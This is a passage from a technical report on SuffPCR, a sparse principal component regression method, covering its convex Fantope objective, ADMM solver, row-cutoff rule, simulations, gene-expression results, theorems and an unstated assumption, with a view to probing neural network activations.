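$$\max_H\; \operatorname{tr}(SH) - \lambda \sum_{i,j} |H_{ij}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \preceq H \preceq I,\;\; \operatorname{tr}(H) = d.$$

The first term is the variance captured, and the second penalises large entries of $H$ instead of counting rows. The constraints require the eigenvalues of $H$ to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $d$. The matrices that satisfy them form a convex set called the Fantope. It contains every projection onto a $d$-dimensional subspace and all averages of such projections. Because the problem is convex, an algorithm can find its global optimum.

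When $S$ is a correlation matrix, we can rewrite the objective in a more revealing way. Every diagonal entry of $S$ is 1 and the diagonal of $H$ adds up to $d$, so the objective equals

$$d(1-\lambda) + \sum_{i \neq j}\left(S_{ij}H_{ij} - \lambda|H_{ij}|\right).$$

The first part is constant. In the second part, a pair of variables can raise the total only if their correlation is greater than $\lambda$ in absolute value. In the three-column example from the start of the report, the first two columns have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent. With $d = 1$, the direction that combines the first two columns scores $1.9 - 2\lambda$ and any single column scores $1 - \lambda$, so FPS chooses the pair whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.9. *R/find_t.R* (2022), part of the SuffPCR software, therefore finds each variable's largest correlation with any other variable and, by default, spreads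 its candidate values of $\lambda$ between the highest and lowest of these.

SuffPCR therefore searches for groups of correlated variables. A variable with no correlation above $\lambda$ adds nothing to the sum, and tends to be selected only when the groups leave some of the $d$ dimensions unused. SuffPCR could easily miss a single neuron that responded to a concept but correlated with no other neuron, even if that neuron predicted the label perfectly.

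### Solving the problem, and what it costs

The penalty and the constraints are each simple to handle alone but awkward together. FPS uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of $H$ and gradually forces them to agree. Copy $A$ satisfies the constraints, copy $B$ is sparse, and a third matrix $C$ accumulates the difference between them. $B$ and $C$ start at zero, and each round makes three updates:

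$$A \leftarrow \operatorname{Proj}(B - C + S/\lambda), \qquad B \leftarrow \operatorname{Soft}(A + C), \qquad C \leftarrow C + A - B.$$

"Soft" moves every entry towards zero by 1 and sets entries between $-1$ and 1 to exactly zero. "Proj" finds the closest matrix in the Fantope. It computes the eigenvalues of its input, subtracts the same constant from all of them, and cuts off the results at 0 and 1, choosing the constant so that they add up to $d$. For eigenvalues of 1.9, 1 and 0.1 and $d = 1$, the constant is 0.95 and the new eigenvalues are 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The rounds continue until $A$ and $B$ nearly match and $B$ has almost stopped changing, which Ding and colleagues found takes a few dozen rounds.

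The projection is the slow update. A full eigendecomposition takes time proportional to $p^3$, so doubling the number of variables multiplies the time by eight, and FPS's designers advised against using more than a thousand variables. The projection sets most eigenvalues to zero, so SuffPCR computes only a handful of the largest, and it starts each round's search from the previous round's eigenvectors. With about 20,000 genes, this made the computation nearly ten times faster.

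The computation in each round then grows roughly with $p^2$, since the algorithm still has to store and update $p \times p$ matrices. For the 16,384 neurons in one layer of the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues probed, each matrix would have 268 million entries and take up about 2 gigabytes at double precision. The number of examples affects only the calculation of $S$, which happens once.

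### Cutting the list and fitting the outcome

FPS alone rarely produces a short list of variables. Its penalty acts on individual entries of $H$, so with noisy data many variables end up with small but nonzero rows. A regression on the subspace would use all of these variables. SuffPCR's main addition is a rule for removing these rows.

The rule takes the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $B$, computes the squared length of each row, and sorts these values from smallest to largest. To find the "elbow" where the values jump from noise to signal, it considers each possible split of the list in two. For each split, it multiplies the variance within each part by the number of values in that part and adds the two results. It places the cutoff where this total turns sharply upwards.

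Suppose five variables have a squared row length of 0.02 and three have 0.3. As the split moves up the list, the total falls to zero after the fifth value, then jumps when the first 0.3 joins the lower part. The rule therefore sets the five small rows to zero. The software differs slightly from the published description. *R/find_t.R* returns the last value before the jump and removes only the rows strictly below it, so it can keep one noise variable too many.

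SuffPCR then regresses the outcome on the $d$ coordinates $X\widehat{V}_d$, where $\widehat{V}_d$ holds the directions that remain after the cut. It uses least squares if the outcome is a number and logistic regression if it is a yes-or-no label. As in ordinary principal component regression, multiplying $\widehat{V}_d$ by the fitted coefficients $\hat\gamma$ gives one weight per variable, $\hat\beta = \widehat{V}_d\hat\gamma$.

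The main program, *R/suffPCR.R*, uses the outcome only in this last regression. The outcome otherwise matters only for tuning, when the researcher compares prediction errors to choose $\lambda$ and sometimes $d$. For any given $\lambda$ and $d$, the list of variables is the same whatever the outcome. Someone who probed one set of activations for past tense and then for sentiment would choose from the same few lists both times, although the weights would differ.

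The last regression also has no penalty, so nearly every variable on the list gets a nonzero weight. If a group in the subspace is unrelated to the outcome, its variables stay on the list with small weights. A variable on the list therefore belongs to one of the strongest correlated groups in the data, but only the weights indicate whether that group predicts the outcome.

### A variable with no covariance and a large coefficient

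A two-factor example shows how SuffPCR can succeed where screening fails, and what it needs in order to do so. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be independent factors with variance 1, and let

$$x_1 = \frac{2u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{2u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y = u_1 - 2u_2.$$

The covariance with $y$ is $(2 - 2)/\sqrt2 = 0$ for $x_1$ and $4/\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ for $x_2$. Solving for the factors gives $y \approx -1.06x_1 + 1.77x_2$, so both variables have large coefficients. Screening drops $x_1$, and a regression on $x_2$ alone explains 64 per cent of the variance in $y$.

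The software for supervised principal components can bring back discarded variables. It scores every variable by its correlation with the fitted predictor, shrinks the scores, and uses them as weights. Here the predictor is a multiple of $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.6 with $x_1$. So $x_1$ can return to the list, but with a positive weight even though its true coefficient is negative.

SuffPCR does not use the covariances with $y$ to choose variables. If the two-dimensional principal subspace is the plane spanned by $x_1$ and $x_2$, both variables have nonzero rows, so SuffPCR keeps both. The regression on two components then recovers both coefficients.

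The other columns in the table determine whether this plane is the principal subspace. After standardisation, the two principal directions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variances of 1.6 and 0.4, while a column unrelated to all the others has variance 1. If the table contains such columns and $d = 2$, the second dimension goes to them and the direction $x_1 - x_2$ is lost. SuffPCR would still list both variables, but it would give them equal positive weights and explain only 20 per cent of the variance in $y$, which is worse than screening.

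Larger groups solve this problem. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ each belong to a group of five near-copies, the two variances become about 8 and 2, and both directions rank above the unrelated columns. SuffPCR then keeps all ten variables and gives them the right signs, while screening still drops the five near-copies in the $x_1$ group.

### Simulations

The main simulation in the SuffPCR article has this grouped structure. It uses 100 examples and 1,000 variables, 15 of which have nonzero true coefficients. These 15 form three groups of five, and the noise is so low that variables in the same group have correlations above 0.99. Ding and colleagues set the coefficients so that the third group has zero covariance with the outcome. They gave SuffPCR the correct number of dimensions, three, and repeated the simulation 50 times.

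SuffPCR generally selected the right variables. It also predicted better than an "oracle", a least-squares regression on the 15 true variables. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the oracle having to estimate 15 coefficients, while SuffPCR needs only three once it has the subspace. Supervised principal components ignored the third group, so its error was about a thousand times larger. SuffPCR also had a much lower error than FPS without the cutoff rule, so removing the small rows improved predictions as well as shortening the list of variables.

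The lasso could not find all 15 variables at any penalty, as expected with near-copies. The article is inconsistent about the elastic net. According to the text, it was among the methods that failed to identify five variables, but according to a figure caption, its selection was almost perfect.

In a second simulation, only ten variables had nonzero coefficients, and all ten also had nonzero covariance with the outcome. Supervised principal components had the lowest prediction error, and SuffPCR's was slightly higher. But SuffPCR selected the correct variables more often, so screening can give a less accurate list of variables even when its assumption holds.

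When the data had three dimensions and SuffPCR used only one, its error was higher than any other method's. Using five did little harm, although Ding and colleagues expect performance to decline as $d$ grows further. If the right number is unknown, it is therefore probably safer to guess high, though SuffPCR will then select more variables.

All these simulations use data from the model SuffPCR was designed for, with a few strong groups and independent noise everywhere else. Another test used measurements of 939 microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) from lung cancer patients. The researchers computed the first two principal directions of these data, kept the 20 largest rows, set the other rows to zero, added noise and generated an artificial outcome. SuffPCR again predicted well. Supervised principal components ranked the variables slightly better, but its final selection had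 much worse precision and recall. Because the researchers imposed the sparsity, the test can't show whether real measurements have a row-sparse subspace.

### Five gene data sets

For real outcomes, Ding and colleagues tried to predict the logarithm of survival or follow-up time in five public data sets, each with between 78 and 253 patients. They randomly split the patients into 40 per cent for training, 30 per cent for tuning and 30 per cent for testing, and averaged the results over ten such splits. SuffPCR used three dimensions and the best of five values of $\lambda$.

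The table gives the mean squared error on the test patients, with the average number of selected variables in brackets. AIMER is an earlier method by Ding and McDonald that starts from a screened set of genes and tries to recover the information lost in screening. DSPCA is the one-dimensional sparse PCA method that FPS generalises. Ridge regression and random forests, which average many decision trees, both use every variable.

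| Method | Breast cancer 1 | Breast cancer 2 | Lymphoma | Leukaemia | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuffPCR | 0.598 (80) | 0.417 (121) | 0.707 (48) | 1.957 (75) | 0.197 (27) |
| Lasso | 0.714 (7) | 0.462 (39) | 0.699 (31) | 2.100 (3) | 0.226 (4) |
| Elastic net | 0.685 (41) | 0.452 (104) | 0.687 (87) | 2.082 (5) | 0.233 (20) |
| Supervised principal components | 0.619 (59) | 0.418 (823) | 0.768 (67) | 2.324 (62) | 0.280 (62) |
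| AIMER | 0.663 (76) | 0.419 (795) | 0.700 (76) | 1.974 (36) | 0.212 (50) |
| DSPCA | 0.613 (4,374) | 0.456 (7,880) | 0.725 (1,342) | 1.978 (2,742) | 0.204 (305) |
| Ridge regression | 0.633 (all) | 0.433 (all) | 0.677 (all) | 2.045 (all) | 0.211 (all) |
| Random forest | 0.552 (all) | 0.398 (all) | 0.661 (all) | 2.028 (all) | 0.206 (all) |

SuffPCR had the lowest error of the methods that select genes on four of the five data sets. On those four, its error was 7 to 16 per cent lower than the lasso's, but at most 4 per cent lower than the closest competitor's. On the second breast cancer set, it beat supervised principal components by only 0.3 per cent, though that method used almost seven times as many genes. The article gives no measure of spread for these averages, and the test sets had only about 23 to 76 patients, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

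On lymphoma, SuffPCR did worse than the elastic net, the lasso and AIMER. Ridge regression and random forests did better than all the methods that select variables, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign that many genes affect survival in this disease. Random forests also beat SuffPCR on both breast cancer sets. On leukaemia and lung cancer, SuffPCR beat every method that used all the variables, so using fewer genes did not reduce accuracy on those two sets.

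SuffPCR selects only a small share of the thousands of genes measured, but more than the lasso. It selected 80 genes on the first breast cancer set, where the lasso selected 7, and 75 on leukaemia, where the lasso selected 3. Much of this difference arises because SuffPCR is designed to keep whole groups of genes, while the lasso would keep one gene from each. Still, most of SuffPCR's lists are closer to 50 or 100 genes than to the five that Ding and colleagues gave as an example of a convenient number to study.

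Even so, 75 genes may be too few. In the test of screening on leukaemia data, about 200 genes had nonzero coefficients when 99.9 per cent of the entries in $\Sigma^{-1}$ were zero. A list of 75 would miss more than 60 per cent of those genes, so SuffPCR would do worse than screening by that standard.

The number of genes selected also varied. When Ding and colleagues refitted SuffPCR to the leukaemia data to select genes for biological interpretation, it chose only four, compared with an average of 75 over the ten splits. On the first breast cancer set, it chose 28, compared with an average of 80. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the cutoff is harder with real data than in simulations.

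The gains were smaller in classification, where the aim was to predict a yes-or-no survival status.

| Method | Breast cancer | Lymphoma | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuffPCR | 61.0% (100) | 60.4% (103) | 59.4% (95) |
| Logistic lasso | 60.0% (7) | 56.9% (5) | 57.6% (9) |
| Logistic ridge | 58.1% (all) | 61.0% (all) | 57.0% (all) |

SuffPCR was between 1 and 4 percentage points more accurate than the lasso, but it used at least ten times as many genes. Since 57 per cent of the lymphoma patients died, predicting death for every patient would be about as accurate as the lasso and only about 3 points less accurate than SuffPCR. Most probes predict a yes-or-no concept, so these results are the closest to how probes are used. But the outcomes are so hard to predict from gene expression that the results are little evidence of how SuffPCR would do on an easier problem.

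### What the lymphoma genes had in common

Ding and colleagues also examined which genes SuffPCR selected for lymphoma, choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation and fitting the model to all 240 patients. It selected 87 columns, which covered only 32 different genes and two unidentified sequence fragments, because the data often contained several measurements of the same gene.

Seventeen of the genes encode proteins of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins. Another nine belong to the major histocompatibility complex (MHC) class II system, which cells use to display fragments of foreign proteins to the immune system. Earlier studies had linked high levels of ribosomal proteins to poor survival in this lymphoma and found that some of these tumours evade the immune system by reducing their MHC class II proteins. SuffPCR recovered these two real biological groups from the correlations alone,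 without any information about which genes belonged together.

This is good evidence that SuffPCR can find unlabelled groups, but weaker evidence that the groups matter for survival, because survival affected the selection only through the choice of $\lambda$. Genes that encode parts of the same cellular machinery are often expressed together, so sparse PCA might have found the same two groups whatever the researchers wanted to predict. Lymphoma was also the data set on which SuffPCR predicted worse than the lasso. The evidence linking the groups to survival therefore comes mostly from the earlier studies.

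The researchers also predicted the amount of virus in 413 people with COVID-19 from the activity of 9,435 genes. SuffPCR selected 59 genes, including several from the immune response that the original study of these patients had also identified. This time the researchers used cross-validation to choose between 3, 5 and 15 dimensions, and 15 performed best. That was the largest option, so the best number may have been higher, and the three dimensions used for the cancer data may have been too few for some outcomes.

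### Other ways to combine sparse PCA and regression

SuffPCR first estimates the subspace, then fits the outcome. Kawano, Fujisawa and colleagues had already proposed doing both at once in *Sparse principal component regression with adaptive loading* (2014), because they were concerned that components found without using the outcome may be only weakly related to it. *Sparse principal component regression for generalized linear models* (2016) extended their method to other kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no labels and counts.

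A later version, from Kawano (2020), in *Sparse principal component regression via singular value decomposition approach*, minimises

$$\frac1n\|y - \beta_0\mathbf{1} - XV\beta\|^2 + \frac{w}{n}\|X - ZV^\top\|^2 + \lambda_V\|V\|_1 + \lambda_\beta\|\beta\|_1$$

subject to $V^\top V = I$. Here $V$ holds the directions, $\beta$ holds one coefficient per component, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $Z$ holds each example's coordinates. The first term is the prediction error, the second is the error in reconstructing the data, and the last two push entries of $V$ and $\beta$ towards zero. The researcher sets $w$: a small value favours accurate prediction, and a large one favours directions that describe the data well.

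This approach can find a low-variance direction that predicts the outcome. In the two-factor example without copies, $x_1 - x_2$ has less variance than every unrelated column, so SuffPCR would need nearly all the dimensions to reach it. With a small enough $w$, the prediction term would favor including it from the start. The penalty on $\beta$ can also remove a whole component that doesn't help prediction, whereas SuffPCR keeps the variables of every component.

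The one-stage approach has disadvantages too. It penalises individual entries of $V$, so it doesn't specifically favour zero rows. The condition $V^\top V = I$ makes the problem non-convex, so the result may depend on where the algorithm starts. The directions also depend on the labels, so a researcher would have to re-estimate them for every concept and couldn't use unlabelled activations alone.

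Researchers have also continued to develop the screening approach. Paul, Bair and colleagues (2007), in *"Pre-conditioning" for feature selection and regression in high-dimensional problems*, used supervised principal components to reduce noise in the outcome before selecting variables. In the two-factor example, the cleaned outcome would be a multiple of $x_2$, so the selection step would not need $x_1$. Costantini (2024), in *Generalized Supervised Principal Component Regression*, released software that extends supervised principal components to yes-or-no and other discrete data, for both outcomes and predictors.

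## What do the method's guarantees promise, and what do they assume?

Ding and colleagues prove two theorems about SuffPCR, one bounding its prediction error and the other the number of variables it gets wrong. Both theorems depend on the link between a zero row in the principal subspace and a zero coefficient, and that link needs an assumption that the paper doesn't list.

### From a zero row to a zero coefficient

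Proposition 1 concerns the linear model $y = x^\top\beta^* + \varepsilon$ when the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has only $d$ nonzero eigenvalues. If $v_j$ is row $j$ of $V_d$, then

$$\|v_j\| = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \beta^*_j = 0.$$

The proof takes one line. If $v_j$ is zero, row $j$ of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is zero as well, and so is entry $j$ of $\beta^* = \Sigma^{-1}\Phi$. (A matrix with zero eigenvalues has no ordinary inverse, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ must mean the pseudoinverse here, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero.)

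Taken literally, the proposition covers very little. If only $d$ directions have any variance and variable $j$ contributes to none of them, then variable $j$ is constant and can't help predict anything. Ding and colleagues add that the same intuition holds for data with variance in every direction if there is a gap between the $d$-th eigenvalue and the next. SuffPCR relies on this extension, but a gap alone does not justify it.

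### The six assumptions

In the table below, $\ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, the variances along its principal directions, and $a_1 \ge \dots \ge a_d$ are the strengths of the $d$ hidden factors that drive the data. As before, $H = V_dV_d^\top$, so $H_{jj}$ is the squared length of row $j$ of $V_d$.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | $y_i = x_i^\top\beta^* + \varepsilon_i$, with normal $\varepsilon_i$ | The outcome is a weighted sum of the variables plus noise |
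| A2 | $x_i \sim N_p(0, \Sigma)$ | The variables follow a joint normal distribution |
| A3 | $\Sigma = VLV^\top$ | $V$ holds the principal directions and $L$ their variances |
| A4 | $\ell_i = a_i^2 + \sigma_x^2$ for $i \le d$, $\ell_i = \sigma_x^2$ for $i > d$, and $a_1 - a_d > 0$ | A few directions stand out from noise that is equal in every direction |
| A5 | At most $s$ of the $H_{jj}$ are nonzero, and each of these exceeds $2\tau$ | The subspace involves few variables, and none of them only slightly |
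| A6 | $n > (s^2 + d)\log p$ eventually, as $n$ and $p$ grow | There are enough examples |

A3 holds for every covariance matrix. A2 is stronger than the sparse PCA step needs. Vu and colleagues prove their bound for FPS whenever the data have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. They prove a similar bound, with no condition on the tails, for a version of FPS that uses Kendall's tau, a correlation based on ranks. A1 matters more for probes because it requires a numerical outcome, so neither theorem covers the logistic version of SuffPCR, which a researcher would use for a yes-or-no concept.

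The gap in A4 is almost certainly a misprint, though it appears in both the preprint and the journal version. It is written as $a_1 - a_d$, the difference in strength between the strongest factor and the weakest one kept. The bound from Vu and colleagues instead requires a positive eigengap $\delta = \ell_d - \ell_{d+1}$, which under A4 means $a_d^2 > 0$. The printed condition would rule out every model with $d = 1$, where $a_1 - a_d$ is zero. It would also allow strengths of 2 and 0, although the second direction would then be indistinguishable from noise. The main simulation uses strengths of 3, 2 and 1, which satisfy both conditions.

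### The two theorems

Both theorems set the FPS penalty $\lambda$ to a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. In Theorem 1, if the cutoff $t$ for removing small rows is below $2\tau$, then

$$\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta - \beta^*)\|^2 = O_P\!\left(\frac{(s^2 + d)\log p}{n}\right).$$

The left side is the average squared difference between SuffPCR's predictions and those of the true coefficients. The symbol $O_P$ means that, with probability as close to 1 as we like, this average is at most some unknown constant times the expression in brackets.

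Theorem 2 concerns the list of variables. Let $A$ be the true support and $\hat A$ the set of variables that SuffPCR selects. If $\tau < t < 2\tau$, the number of variables that are in one set but not the other satisfies

$$|\hat A \,\triangle\, A| = O_P\!\left(\frac{s^2\log p}{n}\right).$$

The proof of Theorem 1 splits the prediction error into two parts. The first comes from estimating $d$ regression coefficients from noisy outcomes, which contributes an error of order $d/n$ even if we know the subspace exactly. The second comes from estimating the subspace. Vu and colleagues bound the subspace error by a constant times $(\ell_1/\delta)\,s\sqrt{\log p/n}$, and squaring this gives the $s^2\log p/n$ in both theorems.

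Only the first part inherently depends on labels, so extra unlabelled activations could reduce the second, though Ding and colleagues do not prove a version of their guarantee for this case.

The constant in the theorems includes the factor $\ell_1/\delta$. This factor may be large if one direction dominates the data, because errors in estimating that direction can obscure the differences between the weaker ones.

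Whether these guarantees are near-optimal, as Ding and colleagues describe them, depends on the noise level. The FPS bound on the subspace error exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{\ell_1/\ell_{d+1}}\,\sqrt{s/d}$. In the main SuffPCR simulation, the strongest direction has variance 9 and the noise has variance 0.00056, so the factor is about 280.

### How many examples are enough?

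The main simulation has $s = 15$, $d = 3$ and $p = 1{,}000$. It has 100 examples, but it would need more than about 1,575 ($228 \times 6.9$) to satisfy the inequality in A6. A larger version with 5,000 variables has 200 examples and would need about 1,940. A6 describes what happens eventually as $n$ and $p$ grow, so no single data set can violate it. Still, the theorems can't explain why SuffPCR did so well in these simulations.

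A more likely explanation is that the groups were very easy to detect. Variables in the same group had correlations above 0.99, while the largest chance correlation among 1,000 unrelated variables with 100 examples is about 0.45. Any penalty between these two values would separate the groups from the noise.

The five cancer data sets are also far too small to satisfy the inequality. With three dimensions, none has enough patients for $s$ to exceed 4, while SuffPCR selected an average of 27 to 121 genes. Activations are more promising because examples are easy to collect. A five-dimensional subspace that involves 50 of 16,384 neurons would require about 24,300 of them.

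A6 is also too weak to guarantee a list with no mistakes. It keeps $s^2\log p/n$ below 1, so the number of mistakes stays below some unknown constant. For that number to reach zero with near certainty, $n$ would have to grow faster than $s^2\log p$.

### A threshold that no one can check

The range for $t$ in Theorem 2 depends on $\tau$, which depends on the smallest nonzero row of the true subspace. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't verify this condition in practice, though they found their elbow rule seemed to work well. They also note that both theorems assume ideal values of $\lambda$ and $t$, whereas a real analysis chooses them from the data.

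We can see what the threshold does by counting mistakes. Let $\hat H$ be the estimate of $H$. If SuffPCR wrongly keeps a variable, then $H_{jj} = 0$ but $\hat H_{jj} \ge t$, so the estimate is off by at least $t$. If it wrongly drops one, then $H_{jj} > 2\tau$ but $\hat H_{jj} < t$, so the estimate is off by more than $2\tau - t$. Adding up the squared errors gives

$$t^2\,(\text{wrongly kept}) + (2\tau - t)^2\,(\text{wrongly dropped}) \;\le\; \|\hat H - H\|_F^2,$$

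where the right side is the sum of squared errors over all entries. The safest choice is $t = \tau$, which lies at the very edge of the printed range. A threshold just below $2\tau$ satisfies the condition in the theorem but gives almost no protection against dropping relevant variables. A threshold somewhat below $\tau$ falls outside the range but still limits both kinds of mistake.

At $t = \tau$, the number of mistakes is at most $\|\hat H - H\|_F^2/\tau^2$. The theorem treats $\tau$ as fixed, but $\tau$ can't stay fixed as $s$ grows. The diagonal entries of $H$ add up to $d$, so the smallest of the $s$ nonzero entries is at most $d/s$, and $\tau$ must be below $d/(2s)$. With this limit on $\tau$, the bound's rate is at least $4s^4\log p/(d^2n)$, up to a constant. In the main simulation, every relevant row has a squared length of 0.2, so $\tau$ is below 0.1 and dividing by $\tau^2$ multiplies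 the bound by more than 100.

### The missing assumption

Suppose all the variables are independent, $x_1$ has variance 5, $x_2$ has variance 3, and every other variable has variance 1. The outcome is $y = x_3$ plus noise. With $d = 2$, the principal subspace is the plane spanned by $x_1$ and $x_2$. This example satisfies A1 to A5, with $s = 2$ and factor strengths of 2 and $\sqrt2$, and it also satisfies A6 if the sample is large enough.

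SuffPCR will not find $x_3$, however much data it has. As the sample grows, it identifies the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$ more precisely, sets the row for $x_3$ to zero, and regresses the outcome on two variables unrelated to it. The prediction error in Theorem 1 approaches 1, the variance of $x_3$, instead of zero. The list of selected variables contains two wrong ones and omits the right one, so the error in Theorem 2 stays at 3.

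This example uses raw variances, as the theorems do. SuffPCR standardises the columns first, which would make these variances equal. But we can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with two independent groups, each made of five near-copies of the original variable. After standardisation, each group has a direction with variance close to 5, while $x_3$ has variance 1, so SuffPCR still leaves out $x_3$.

The theorems fail here because their proof uses a further assumption, that the true coefficients lie in the principal subspace:

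$$\beta^* = V_d\,r \quad\text{for some vector } r.$$

Ding and colleagues note this fact about their model in the supplement and use it in the proof. It holds in their simulations because they generate the outcome from the same hidden factors that generate the variables. They introduce the theorems as results about that factor model, so they may have meant to include the assumption. But A1 allows any coefficients, so a reader who checked only A1 to A6 would miss the most demanding requirement.

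If the assumption is only slightly wrong, predictions may still be good. Suppose $\beta^* = V_dr + w$, where $w$ is perpendicular to the subspace. With unlimited data, SuffPCR recovers $V_dr$ but misses $w$, so its prediction error approaches $w^\top\Sigma w$, which is at most $\ell_{d+1}\|w\|^2$. This is small when the remaining directions have little variance. The list of selected variables can still be wrong, because SuffPCR omits any variable that appears only in $w$, however large its coefficient, since its row in $V_d$ is zero.

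The assumption also restricts how correlated variables can affect the outcome. Near-copies have almost identical rows in $V_d$, so they must have almost identical coefficients. An outcome that depends on only one of two near-copies violates the assumption, as in the earlier example where the outcome equalled one of two highly correlated columns.

It also narrows SuffPCR's advantage over marginal screening. When the true coefficients lie in the subspace, the covariances with the outcome are $\Phi = \Sigma\beta^* = V_dL_dr$, where $L_d$ holds the $d$ largest eigenvalues. If $d = 1$ or these eigenvalues are all equal, $\Phi$ is a multiple of $\beta^*$. Every variable with a nonzero coefficient then has a nonzero covariance with the outcome, so screening would find it with enough data. To find variables that screening would miss however much data it had, SuffPCR has to keep at least two directions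 with different variances.

Theorem 2 needs one more condition, that every variable with a nonzero row in the subspace also has a nonzero coefficient. The theorem relies on a result that Vu and colleagues proved for variables with nonzero rows, not for those with nonzero coefficients. Suppose there are two independent groups of five variables, and the outcome depends only on the first group. All six assumptions can hold, and the true coefficients lie in the subspace, but SuffPCR keeps both groups, so it selects five wrong variables at any sample size.

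### A correlated variable that does not matter

We can now return to the example that defeated screening and the lasso. The outcome is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, and $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them but a true coefficient of zero. The principal directions are

$$\tfrac12(1, 1, \sqrt2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1, 0), \qquad \tfrac12(1, 1, -\sqrt2),$$

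with variances of 1.85, 1 and 0.15. The first direction gives $x_3$ more weight than either relevant variable, so every principal subspace includes $x_3$, whatever the value of $d$.

The penalty in FPS does not help. A pair of variables raises the FPS score only if their correlation exceeds $\lambda$, and both of the correlated pairs include $x_3$. With $d = 1$ and $\lambda$ below 0.3, FPS keeps all three variables. Between 0.3 and 0.6, pairing $x_3$ with $x_1$ scores the same as pairing it with $x_2$. Pairing $x_1$ with $x_2$ never scores higher than a pair that includes $x_3$, because the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero.

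If SuffPCR keeps all three variables and uses only the first direction, its weights approach 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, with the largest on $x_3$, whose true coefficient is zero. This mistake would be hard to detect from accuracy, because these weights explain 92 per cent of the variance in $y$, compared with 78 per cent for the two variables that screening chose. Adding the second direction changes nothing, since it is unrelated to $y$. With all three directions, SuffPCR becomes ordinary least squares and the weight on $x_3$ shrinks towards zero, but $x_3$ remains among the selected variables.

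The lasso also kept $x_3$, but it does better than SuffPCR here because a light penalty leaves $x_3$ with a small weight. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ involves the first and last principal directions equally, so the true coefficients are not in the leading subspace. SuffPCR does not need the lasso's irrepresentable condition, but it assumes instead that correlated variables act together.

### When irrelevant variables correlate with relevant ones

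A4 makes every variable outside the subspace uncorrelated with every variable in it. Lei and Vu (2015), in *Sparsistency and Agnostic Inference in Sparse PCA*, studied what happens to FPS when this is not exactly true. Let $J$ be the set of $s$ variables with nonzero rows in the principal subspace. Their limited correlation condition is

$$\frac{8s}{\delta}\;\max_{j \notin J}\Big(\sum_{i \in J}\Sigma_{ji}^2\Big)^{1/2} \le 1 - \alpha \qquad\text{for some } 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

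where $\delta$ is again the eigengap. To check it, we take each variable outside $J$, square its covariances with the variables in $J$, add them up and take the square root. The largest result must be small compared with $\delta/(8s)$. With enough data, a suitable penalty and large enough rows, FPS then selects exactly $J$ with high probability.

Lei and Vu give an example with three variables and $d = 1$. The first two variables each have variance 0.9, and their covariance is 0.8. The third has variance 1, and its covariances with the first and second are $t$ and $-t$, where $t$ is a small number rather than a cutoff. The leading direction is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, so $J$ contains the first two variables. The third has the largest variance, so a method that kept high-variance variables would select the wrong set. The condition holds with $\alpha = 0.3$ whenever $|t| \le 0.02$.

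The opposite signs of $t$ are essential because a variable has a zero row only if its covariances with the variables in $J$ cancel exactly along every leading direction. If both covariances were 0.02, the third variable's row would have a squared length of about 0.0016, and the variable would belong to $J$. In the earlier example, $x_3$ had a covariance of 0.6 with both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the covariances did not cancel.

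The condition becomes much stricter as the list grows. For $s = 50$, the square root for each irrelevant variable must be less than 1/400 of the eigengap. In the best case for standardised data, the 50 variables are near-copies of one another, which gives an eigengap of about 49 and a limit of about 0.12. If an irrelevant variable had equal-sized covariances with all 50, each would have to be below 0.017. With 3,500 examples, chance alone typically produces sample correlations of that size, so even checking the condition would require a large data set.

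Lei and Vu's theorem also states how many examples are enough, up to one unspecified constant. If we set that constant to 1 and use the raw covariances of the main SuffPCR simulation, the formula gives about 11 billion examples, although SuffPCR usually succeeded with 100. The formula assumes that every covariance has an error proportional to the variance of the strongest direction, but the errors for the noise variables in the simulation are far smaller. The theorem is more useful for identifying what makes the problem harder than for choosing a sample size.

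The limited correlation condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In *Sparse PCA with Oracle Property*, Gu, Wang and Liu (2023) replaced the L1 penalty in FPS with one that stops growing for large entries, and added a small squared penalty to keep the problem convex. They proved that this estimator can find exactly the right variables without the condition. Their proof instead requires the entry of $H$ for every pair of relevant variables to be large enough. The entries between two unrelated groups are zero, so the result does not cover the grouped data that SuffPCR was designed for.

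Their simulations, which used 80 examples and 128 variables, show how badly FPS can select variables without a cutoff. When one direction involved five variables, FPS found all five and wrongly kept about 1.5 per cent of the others. When five directions involved ten variables, it found all ten but wrongly kept 87 per cent of the others. One of the new estimators still wrongly kept 60 per cent. SuffPCR's cutoff would probably remove many of the wrongly kept variables, since their rows may be small.

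The limited correlation condition holds in the first simulation because Gu and colleagues gave all the weaker directions the same variance, which makes the covariance between relevant and irrelevant variables exactly zero. They concluded from the method's mistakes in that simulation that the condition must fail there, but the small sample or the choice of penalty is a more likely cause.

Their approach doesn't avoid the $s^2$ in A6 either. If one direction weights $s$ variables equally, each relevant entry of $H$ is $1/s$. Their theorem requires this value to exceed a multiple of $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, so $n$ must exceed a multiple of $s^2\log p$.

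This requirement may be unavoidable. According to Lei and Vu, about $s\log p$ examples are enough in principle to identify the variables, but it is unknown whether any fast algorithm can do so with fewer than about $s^2\log p$. They cite a result for $d = 1$ that links the related task of detecting a sparse direction to the planted clique problem, which is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network. Detecting the direction with so few examples would be at least as hard as solving that problem in a range where researchers believe no fast algorithm works.

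### What remains if nothing is sparse

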